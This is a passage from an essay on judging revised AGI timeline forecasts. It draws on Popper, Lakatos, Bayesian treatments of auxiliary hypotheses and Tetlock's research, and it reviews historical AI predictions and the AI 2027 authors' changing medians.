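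Karl Popper accepted an added assumption if the theory then ruled out more than before. His example was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from sharing the same state. Suppose a forecaster said AGI would arrive by 2030 and it didn't. If she now says that a chip shortage slowed progress, and that AI will return to its earlier pace within a year of the shortage ending, she has made a new prediction that could prove wrong. If she says instead that AGI needed one more breakthrough, which is close, her critics have nothing new to test, because "close" sets no deadline.

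Popper treated changes of definition in the same way. He allowed scientists to redefine a term only if they did so openly and tested the altered theory from the beginning, as a new one. A forecaster who redefines AGI in 2031 is therefore making a new claim with no track record, and the old claim still counts as a failure.

Popper also wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. That works for unqualified predictions but not for forecasts stated as probabilities. The same difficulty arises in physics, where no finite number of observations strictly disproves a statistical law. A forecaster who gives a probability can at most say in advance how much each result would change her estimate.

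### Lakatos and the planet that misbehaved

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's account was too hard on good scientists. He made the point with an invented story in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). An astronomer uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a new planet, and the planet strays from it. He keeps Newton's laws and proposes that a second, unseen planet is pulling on the first, and asks for a bigger telescope to find it. The telescope finds nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet, and asks for a satellite to detect the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. When that explanation also fails, he proposes another, or everyone forgets the matter.

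He had each of his excuses tested, yet Newton's theory was never at risk. So it isn't enough to ask whether an excuse can be tested. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1970) judged a theory by the whole series of versions it goes through. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something the last one did not, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions only explain away failures.

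Astronomy has examples of a good and a bad rescue of a theory, both from Urbain Le Verrier. In 1846 he explained the odd motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune about a degree from where he had said to look. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's motion the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory explained Mercury's motion in 1915. The two rescues had the same form, so astronomers could only tell them apart by looking for the planets.

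Astronomers have postponed a date in a way that meets Lakatos's standard. Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet now named after him would return around the end of 1758. In November 1758, before anyone had seen it, Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and that it would pass closest to the sun in the middle of April 1759, give or take a month. It passed closest on March 13. Clairaut moved the date later, but he gave a cause that other astronomers could check and a new date precise enough to test.

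In a broadcast talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos used Halley's comet as an example of progress and Marxism as an example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society. When it came in Russia, they found an explanation, but Lakatos thought they only ever explained such events afterward.

Lakatos's test has two weaknesses when applied to AGI timelines. First, it sets no deadline. A series of versions can degenerate for years and then recover, so a forecaster on her third date can always say that confirmation is still to come. Second, it is too strict about revisions that aren't attempts to save a failed forecast. Someone who published a full probability distribution in 2025, and in 2031 simply removes the years that have passed, predicts nothing new. Her new median follows from her old beliefs by arithmetic,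 so the test becomes relevant only if she changes those beliefs.

### Dividing the blame

Lakatos's astronomer could keep defending Newton's theory because no theory yields predictions by itself. You can predict a planet's position from Newton's laws only if you also assume that nothing else is pulling on it and that the telescope works. If the planet isn't there, either the laws or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but you can't tell which by logic alone. This is called the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine wrote that we test hypotheses against the evidence "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman, 2019), meaning all together rather than one at a time.

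A missed AGI date also refutes a set of claims taken together. Someone who predicts AGI by the end of 2030 might hold the core claim that current methods are enough if companies apply more computing power, and the side assumption that companies will keep adding it at the present rate. She probably also assumes that no government will intervene and that people will recognize AGI when they see it.

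Probability theory can divide the blame for a missed date between a forecaster's core claim and her side assumption if we know how confident she was of each. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), proposed a way to isolate how much a theory's probability falls purely because a set of claims containing it has proved false. Suppose the core claim has probability h, the side assumption has an independent probability a, and AGI is certain to arrive by 2030 if both are true. By his method, the probability of the core claim after a miss is h(1 − a)/(1 − ha).

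| Core claim before | Side assumption before | Core claim after the miss | Side assumption after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 23% | 62% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |
| 60% | 98% | 3% | 95% |

A missed date counts mostly against whichever part of her forecast a forecaster trusted less. The forecaster in the second row can reasonably keep her core claim and say that computing power must have grown too slowly, because she was never confident that it would grow fast enough. The forecaster in the last row was almost certain that it would, so a miss leaves her with almost no reason to keep her core claim, and blaming computing power now would contradict what she believed before.

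Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that his method relies on a simplification much stronger than it looks. A miss shows that the core claim and the side assumption aren't both true, but it may also be more probable in some of the remaining cases than in others, which the table ignores. Suppose, for the forecaster in the first row, that AGI still has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if current methods are enough but computing power grows too slowly, and no chance if current methods are not enough. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of her core claim to 13% instead of 23%, because under that claim AGI could have arrived by 2030 even with slow growth in computing power. This fuller calculation is closer to an older Bayesian treatment by Jon Dorling, which *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* also prefers to Strevens's. Strevens had objected that Dorling's treatment begs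 the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution.

The fuller calculation also shows how much confidence a good excuse should restore. In 2031 the forecaster can check whether computing power kept growing at the assumed rate. If it did, her core claim is false. If it didn't, her confidence in the claim should rise from 13% to 43%. It should stay below the original 60% because she had given AGI an even chance of arriving despite a slowdown. So even a forecaster whose excuse turns out to be true should end up less confident than she was at the start.

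Some philosophers think prior probabilities have no place in this. Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the Bayesian method doesn't solve Duhem's problem and that scientists often solve it by testing the side assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes a similar case on Popper's behalf. The disagreement matters little for judging a missed AGI date, because on all these views one should check what happened to computing power.

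A more practical weakness of the Bayesian method is that it needs probabilities recorded before the miss. A forecaster who never wrote down how confident she was that computing power would keep growing can say in 2031, perhaps sincerely, that she had always given it a 50% chance.

### What experts say when they are wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts do this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades, on questions such as the future of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. In some of the exercises he also asked for what he called reputational bets. Each expert said how likely an outcome was if her own view was correct, how likely it was if the main rival view was correct, and how much she trusted her own view. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock could use Bayes' rule to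 calculate how much she should now trust her view, and he asked her how much she did.

Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds too little. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes updated their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In two of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident of their view after an unexpected outcome. Experts also tended to misremember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were.

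They had reasons for not moving, and Tetlock sorted these into seven defences. All seven are easy to adapt to AGI.

| Defence | How an AGI forecaster might use it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never held | The forecast assumed that nobody would restrict AI | The original forecast stated that condition |
| Something unforeseen interfered | A war cut off the supply of chips | Chip deliveries fell first, and progress slowed afterwards |
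| It almost happened | One company came very close | Test results from the time |
| Right, but off on timing | It will be 2035 instead of 2030 | The expected intermediate steps have happened, only later |
| Nobody can predict such things | AI progress is chaotic | The forecaster said so earlier and gave wide ranges |
| It was the right mistake to make | Warning too early is better than warning too late | She had kept her warning separate from her estimate |
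| Unlikely things sometimes happen | She only ever said 80% | About 80% of the other things she called 80% likely have happened |

Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed such defences more strongly than experts whose forecasts had come true. The "almost" defence was especially one-sided. Considering the same close calls, experts who had been wrong readily agreed that things had nearly gone their way, while those who had been right seldom thought that they had nearly been wrong.

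Tetlock added that a defence can be correct. In 1995 Quebec voters rejected independence by about one percentage point, so an expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada and said afterwards that it had almost happened was describing the result accurately. A high rate of excuses among people who were wrong means that many of the excuses were probably bad, but to tell which, we have to check each one for the kind of support listed in the last column.

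"Right, but off on timing" is a much weaker defence for a missed AGI forecast than for a missed political one. A specialist who expected a regime to collapse by 1993 and saw it collapse in 1997 had still picked the correct outcome out of several. People who publish AGI timelines mostly agree that AGI will arrive at some point, and their timelines differ in when. Without the date, only the claim that AGI will exist someday remains, and no passing year can contradict it. The defence keeps some value only when the forecaster also predicted the order of events on the way, and that order has held.

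Critics of AI forecasters sometimes make a harsher comparison, to doomsday cults. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who expected a flood to destroy much of the world on December 21, 1954. The flood didn't come, and according to the book, the believers became more committed and began to seek converts. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that this account was false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and that it fell apart soon afterwards. Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered with the group, even faking messages from the spirit world.

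The most famous case is cited as evidence that failed prophets double down, but if Kelly is right, the group mostly gave up. Tetlock's experts are better evidence about forecasters, and they revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

### What can be promised in advance

Popper's demand for agreed criteria and the Bayesian need for earlier numbers both suggest that a forecaster should commit herself before the date arrives. In June 2025, a longtime member of LessWrong who writes as Valentine tried to arrange such a commitment for the whole forum, where many people expect AGI soon and fear it. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine asked readers to agree to stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today".

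Valentine expected people in 2028 to say that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still just around the corner. A friend of his had compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine suspected that part of the fear came from old emotional pain that people projected onto the future. He wanted a counterpart to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell if a price falls too far, because they don't trust themselves to decide well at the time.

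He also anticipated that if the AI 2027 scenario didn't come true, its defenders could excuse the miss by saying it had worked as a warning. He asked readers to work out beforehand what evidence would distinguish a warning that worked from a forecast that was distorted from the start. One possible answer is that a successful warning should have led to a law, a treaty or a delayed training run.

The main objection to a 2028 checkpoint came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. He said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so the checkpoint made no sense for roughly 80% of the predictions on record. Another reader put his median between 2030 and 2032 and said that in 2028 he would still feel he had only a few years left, unless something had clearly blocked progress.

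The strength of this objection depends on how much probability a person had placed on AGI arriving before 2028. Suppose someone whose median was 2031 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 and about 10% a year around her median. If 2028 begins without AGI and she has learned nothing else, her median moves back by about six months. But the invented forecaster whose median was 2030 and whose single most likely year was 2027 had placed 26% before 2028. Her median would move to the end of 2032, and she would have a lot to explain even though her original median had not passed.

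Valentine accepted the point about dates and asked instead what people could observe by 2028 that would give them pause. One reader expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if AI had not transformed the economy by then, and thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more sensible time for a review. Another said it should be clear by 2027 or 2028 whether companies are willing to build training systems that draw five gigawatts, and clear before then whether AI companies' revenues are still growing. On LessWrong, a reader added that if nobody had built AI systems that retain what they learn from their own experience by 2028, that would suggest the problem could take a long time. One commenter proposed that those who expected the end in 2027 commit to relaxing in 2028, and that those who expected it in 2030 or later take a break in 2026 and then get back to work.

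The most impressive reply described a record of revisions. Between 2004 and 2007, its author estimated that superintelligence would arrive around 2035 to 2045. By about 2018 he had moved away from that estimate because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and he returned to it when something like ChatGPT appeared. He also said he would change his mind again if AI progress was still stalled in 2035. Ten years is a long time to wait for a test, but he had already shown that evidence could change his estimate in either direction.

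Valentine's own theory is harder to test than the forecasts he was questioning. He said in the discussion that he expected things to look ever more dire by 2028, either because the danger was real or because the emotional loop was producing that impression. A worsening mood fits both explanations, so it wouldn't be evidence for one over the other. One critic also remarked that a forecast could be distorted by something other than emotional pain. Valentine's trigger was vague as well. "Basically like it does today" referred to June 2025, and since then AI has apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, so by December 2026 the condition already looks unlikely to be met, but someone who finds the mood of 2028 suspiciously familiar could still insist that it has been met.

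As other readers pointed out, a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. A forecaster who was wrong about the date can easily use this distinction to change the subject. The clearest promises prevent this by naming one claim and one observation that would test it, as bets with fixed terms do.

### Five questions to ask about a revision

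Popper, Lakatos, the Bayesians and Tetlock disagree about much, but their tests translate into five questions that anyone can ask when a forecaster or sceptic changes position. There is no passing score, because some of the questions are about candor and others about evidence, and a person can be entirely candid about a bad revision.

1. Did the person concede the original claim? Someone who said flatly that AGI would arrive by a date, or that AI would never do a certain thing, should say that this was wrong. Someone who gave a probability should say what she gave the actual outcome and accept that a rival who gave it more did better.

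2. Did she name a cause that others can check? "Computing power grew half as fast as I assumed" is such a cause, and "it turned out to be harder than expected" isn't, because it only restates the miss. It counts in her favor if she had listed the assumption as doubtful beforehand. A forecaster who only removes the years that have passed needs no cause, as long as her original distribution is there for people to see.

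3. Does the new claim predict anything new? A later date is a prediction of a kind, but if the only thing it forbids lies ten years away, nobody can test it in the meantime. A revised forecast should also imply something about the next year or two that the old one didn't. The same applies to a sceptic with a harder test, who should say what AI's failure on it would show and what he would believe if AI passed.

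4. Would the opposite evidence have moved her the other way? The best proof is a record with changes in both directions. Where there isn't one, she can at least name a result that would have done it, preferably before the next result comes in.

5. Did she announce the change? The new position should appear with a date, next to the old one, and with any new definition or condition spelled out. A forecaster who silently edits a web page, or starts using "AGI" for something else, may have excellent reasons, but she has made it impossible for anyone to keep score. The announcement should also reach the people who relied on the old date, and a correction in a footnote rarely travels as far as a headline.

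## The charge that AGI is always twenty years away

An old complaint about AI forecasters is that they always put human-level AI about twenty years away. That is soon enough to attract money, but most forecasters will have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The complaint rests on a few quotations from the 1950s and 1960s and a 2012 study of 95 predictions, and both support it less well than people assume.

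### Simon's ten years

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America. He and his co-author Allen Newell had recently helped create one of the first AI programs, which found proofs in logic. The published speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Critics would accept music written by a computer "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

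Only the chess prediction was specific enough to fail, and it did in November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The words "important" and "considerable" leave room for argument, and extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that the music prediction had nearly come true already, since Simon told his audience that a competent judge had found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. The speech also included a claim much closer to AGI, that machines would handle every kind of problem people had ever applied their minds to. That claim couldn't fail because its only deadline was "a visible future".

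Simon stood by all of this. *Omni Interview* (Stewart, 1994) introduced him as unrepentant about his past pronouncements. Four years later, the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon's reply, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn.

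Simon admitted he was off by a factor of four on chess, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. Being right about the outcome but wrong about the date counts for more in chess than it would for AGI, because people disagreed about whether a machine could ever beat the champion. But Simon had based his ten-year forecast on the pace of research, and the miss showed that he had misjudged that pace. A forecaster who admits such an error but would reason the same way again has not learned from it.

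### Twenty years, a generation, and three to eight years

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people date it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016) found it in a text from 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, depending on the source used, and both years passed without such machines.

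Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. This excuses him less than it seems to, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs. Simon was predicting which jobs people would still hold, and he made the twenty-year claim separately, about what the technology could do. That claim was false, and Muehlhauser records no later comment on it from Simon.

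Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was vaguer. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but none had by the time he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s, though he could have disputed what "substantially" meant.

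The most embarrassing quotation comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Minsky promises that within three to eight years there will be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky said he never made this statement. Other researchers told Darrach that the forecast was wishful and that they would need 15 years. Those deadlines passed in 1978 and 1985.

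Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s called it made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is not sound evidence that Minsky moved the goalposts, because he may never have made the prediction.

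Minsky's later statements are more telling. By 1981 he was repeating a line from his colleague John McCarthy, that a truly intelligent machine could take anywhere from four to 400 years. In the 1990s he said this had been his view around 1970 too, but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like it before 1977. A range that wide is an honest description of ignorance, but no one alive could live to see it proved wrong. Minsky adopted it without saying that his earlier, testable prediction had failed. McCarthy was more direct. At a conference in 2006 he said his hopes for the field's founding workshop fifty years earlier had not come true because "AI is harder than we thought", though he didn't say what made it harder.

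### One date that did recede

Simon and Minsky weren't pushing a date back year after year, but the mathematician I. J. Good pushed his back at least once. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, plus or minus ten years.

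Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date back by 16 years, so his expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. Clara, the invented forecaster who didn't know the hazard rate, would have made the same revision. Two dates are too few to show that Good reasoned this way, but they are consistent with someone learning from the absence of results. The range he gave around 1994 ended in 2004, and AGI hadn't arrived by then either.

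Then the predictions nearly stopped. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computer power. Researchers had learned to be careful, and in 1984 they coined the term "AI winter" to warn one another about inflated expectations. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists doesn't fit the "twenty years" story either, since only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

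### The study of 95 predictions

The best data behind the complaint comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the author gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the author gave a year with a 50% chance of arrival, he used that. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or something slightly below human level, he used that date unadjusted. He also had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years".

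Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the law failed the test. The law began with predictions about uploading minds into computers. Pattie Maes of MIT reportedly found that those dates matched the predictors' seventieth birthdays, although nobody kept her data. AI Impacts'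 *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the law might still hold for uploading, which could directly save a person from death in a way that human-level AI might not.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she explained that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was made, counting predictions that relied on "expert authority" as predictions by experts and all others as predictions by non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and at least three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong supplied new figures, warning that the data were very sparse.

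| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, and people who work on AGI are the most likely to name a date 10 to 25 years away. They may know more than others, but AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that if only optimists enter a field, its members will be too optimistic even if each judges the evidence without bias.

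AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey results, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, then added some missing predictions, leaving 65. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* records the year by which each person seemed to think AI more likely than not. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method. Age had almost no correlation with how far off people thought AI was (−0.017). If people were predicting that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, older predictors should have named much nearer dates.

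One result favors the complaint. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AGI about equally far away, at a median of roughly 30 years, except that all six made before 1980 were below that median. If the predicted date is always 30 years away, it recedes by a year every year. That isn't irrational in itself, because a constant hazard rate has the same effect, but it means that decades of research hadn't brought the expected date any closer.

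Several things weaken even this result. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the distance had little time to change. About 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. And because AI Impacts dropped most repeat predictions, its data can't show how often the same person postponed their date.

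Armstrong and Sotala's inference from the failed predictions is weaker still. A 1965 prediction that AI would take twenty years was wrong, but a 2012 prediction that it would take 16 to 25 years gives a range of 2028 to 2037, which is when many forecasters now expect AGI. The two predictions look the same on a chart that shows only how many years away AI was thought to be. If AGI does arrive, some people will have correctly predicted it twenty years beforehand.

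### Dates that stand still

A few forecasters have kept roughly the same date for more than a decade. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person by text and tries to tell which is which. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has given a median near 2028 since about 2009. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by then.

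Legg's figures suggest that he took account of fourteen years of news, even though his median stayed at 2028. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. A smooth curve through those three points puts about 30% of his probability before October 2023. AGI hadn't arrived by then, and if he had learned nothing else, his median should have slipped to about 2034. By keeping 2028, he in effect moved his forecast nearly six years earlier.

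News good enough to justify that is easy to find. Between the two interviews, neural networks went from a minority interest to powering chatbots that could write working code. But he would have given Patel the same answer if he had stopped thinking about the question in 2011 and simply repeated his number. To know whether he had reconsidered, we would need his whole distribution again, with new figures for 10% and 90%, and some idea of what would have made him say 2035.

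Kurzweil's case is harder to judge because he gave a single year with no range around it. His method relies heavily on extrapolating the growth of computing power, and a date derived from a trend should not change while the trend holds. That justifies his steadiness about hardware, but not the step from hardware to intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many predictions of this kind never show that AI can be built without new ideas, though they credited Kurzweil with making intermediate predictions that people can check. A critic's forum post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, accuses him of finding ways to declare failed predictions "essentially correct".

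Ray Kurzweil can't easily move his date for the Turing test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, under written rules and with judges to decide. A fixed date leaves less time each year for the prediction to come true, and the forecaster can eventually be proved wrong, whereas someone who says "twenty years" every January never has to face a result. Keeping a date fixed doesn't prove good judgment, though, since Herbert Simon also kept his dates and missed them.

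If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, Kurzweil will have been proven wrong, but Legg won't, because he only ever claimed even odds. Legg told Patel that if 2029 came without AGI, somebody was sure to tell him he had been wrong.

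## The authors of AI 2027, April 2025 to November 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two AI 2027 authors with the fullest public records, have changed their medians every few months, unlike Legg. They moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and usually gave reasons that others could check.

Their personal medians often differ from what their computer models produce. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that could do the job of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete and because other methods gave later dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the technical forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters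 did.

The table gives the two men's medians for AGI, mostly from the list that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from the group's model |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: skills that AI would still lack after mastering existing tests. Lifland: the model's early dates |
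| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure | No unusually fast progress in 2025 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 2030, then December 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in the scenario. Lifland: a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

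### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic that AI could master the best tests of research engineering and still be some way from replacing programmers, because real projects are longer and messier than tests. Kokotajlo added that he probably found this convincing because his intuitions had already been shaped by events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

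Soon after the scenario appeared, someone asked him whether newer AI models and METR's time-horizon measurements had changed his mind again. He said he would wait until summer, because any speedup in the trend would be clear by then and would shorten his timelines. In August he moved his median to the end of 2029.

He had been talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and broadly agreed with him. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt doubted that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Even if it did, he thought full automation of AI research was unlikely to follow quickly enough. He had considered it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it hadn't. He also saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of full automation by 2033, since another year on trend gave more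 reason to trust the trend, but he gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress.

This revision is well justified. Kokotajlo had said in the spring what would shorten his timelines, and when that didn't happen, he lengthened them, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

Lifland changed his forecast partly because of a long critique of the scenario's models, published in June 2025 by a physicist who blogs as titotal. One of titotal's main objections was to the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 months, the third about four, and the infinite series adds up to 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, whatever it was at the start.

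| Growth in time horizon | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 50 months | 33 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 100 months | 44 months |
| Infinite | Never | 50 months |

In the last column, the assumption about the curve largely fixes the date, so it hardly matters how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become. The assumption is defensible, because somebody who can work independently for a year may need few extra skills to work for two, so later doublings could well be easier. But forecasters couldn't tell from the measurements available in 2025 whether doublings were getting easier.

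Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared. He had released an updated model on June 8, though titotal thought most of his objections still applied to it. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one reason. The group came closer to titotal's position in August 2026, when it listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: nobody knew what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, and disagreements about superexponential growth could produce vastly different dates.

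Lifland's other reason in July 2025 was evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI was slowing programmers down. METR had just published a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. If AI was slowing experienced programmers, it probably wasn't yet speeding up AI research, which the scenario required it to do.

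That evidence soon weakened. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR had to change this type of study, partly because developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. Some also kept work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. METR's later estimates ranged from a 4% to a 20% speed-up, which it thought were too low. Lifland was right to respond to the first trial, but a trial of 16 people using early-2025 tools could justify only a provisional change.

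The group then replaced its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

Lifland's dates moved less than the model's because he had already allowed for possible mistakes in the old model. He moved his AGI date from 2033 to 2035 based on the new model's early results. His date for the Automated Coder (AC) was about a year and a half later than the new model's. An AC is an AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His AGI date was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. He therefore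 put about three years between the two milestones, compared with about six in the model.

### How newspapers got a larger delay

The newspapers that overstated the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast in January 2026 had compared the scenario's modal year with a date from the group's new website. That date came from setting every input in the model to its median and running the model once, though readers could easily mistake it for a median forecast. The AI Futures Project warned that this method can give a very different answer from the median of many simulations.

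Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so adding the medians gives four years for the project. But of the nine equally likely combinations, four take four years or less and five take at least ten, so the median for the whole project is ten years.

The date also came from Lifland's settings, and the group later made Kokotajlo's settings the default. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years.

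The newspapers made real mistakes, but the group had made them easy to make. It had put an explanation of the settings at the top left of the page, and it admitted that it hadn't shown its new modal date prominently. Gary Marcus had received the full draft and its background forecasts before publication, while most people had only the title to go on.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. METR had revised its measurements, and newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his from five and a half to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the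 time horizon AC would need, from three years of human work to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

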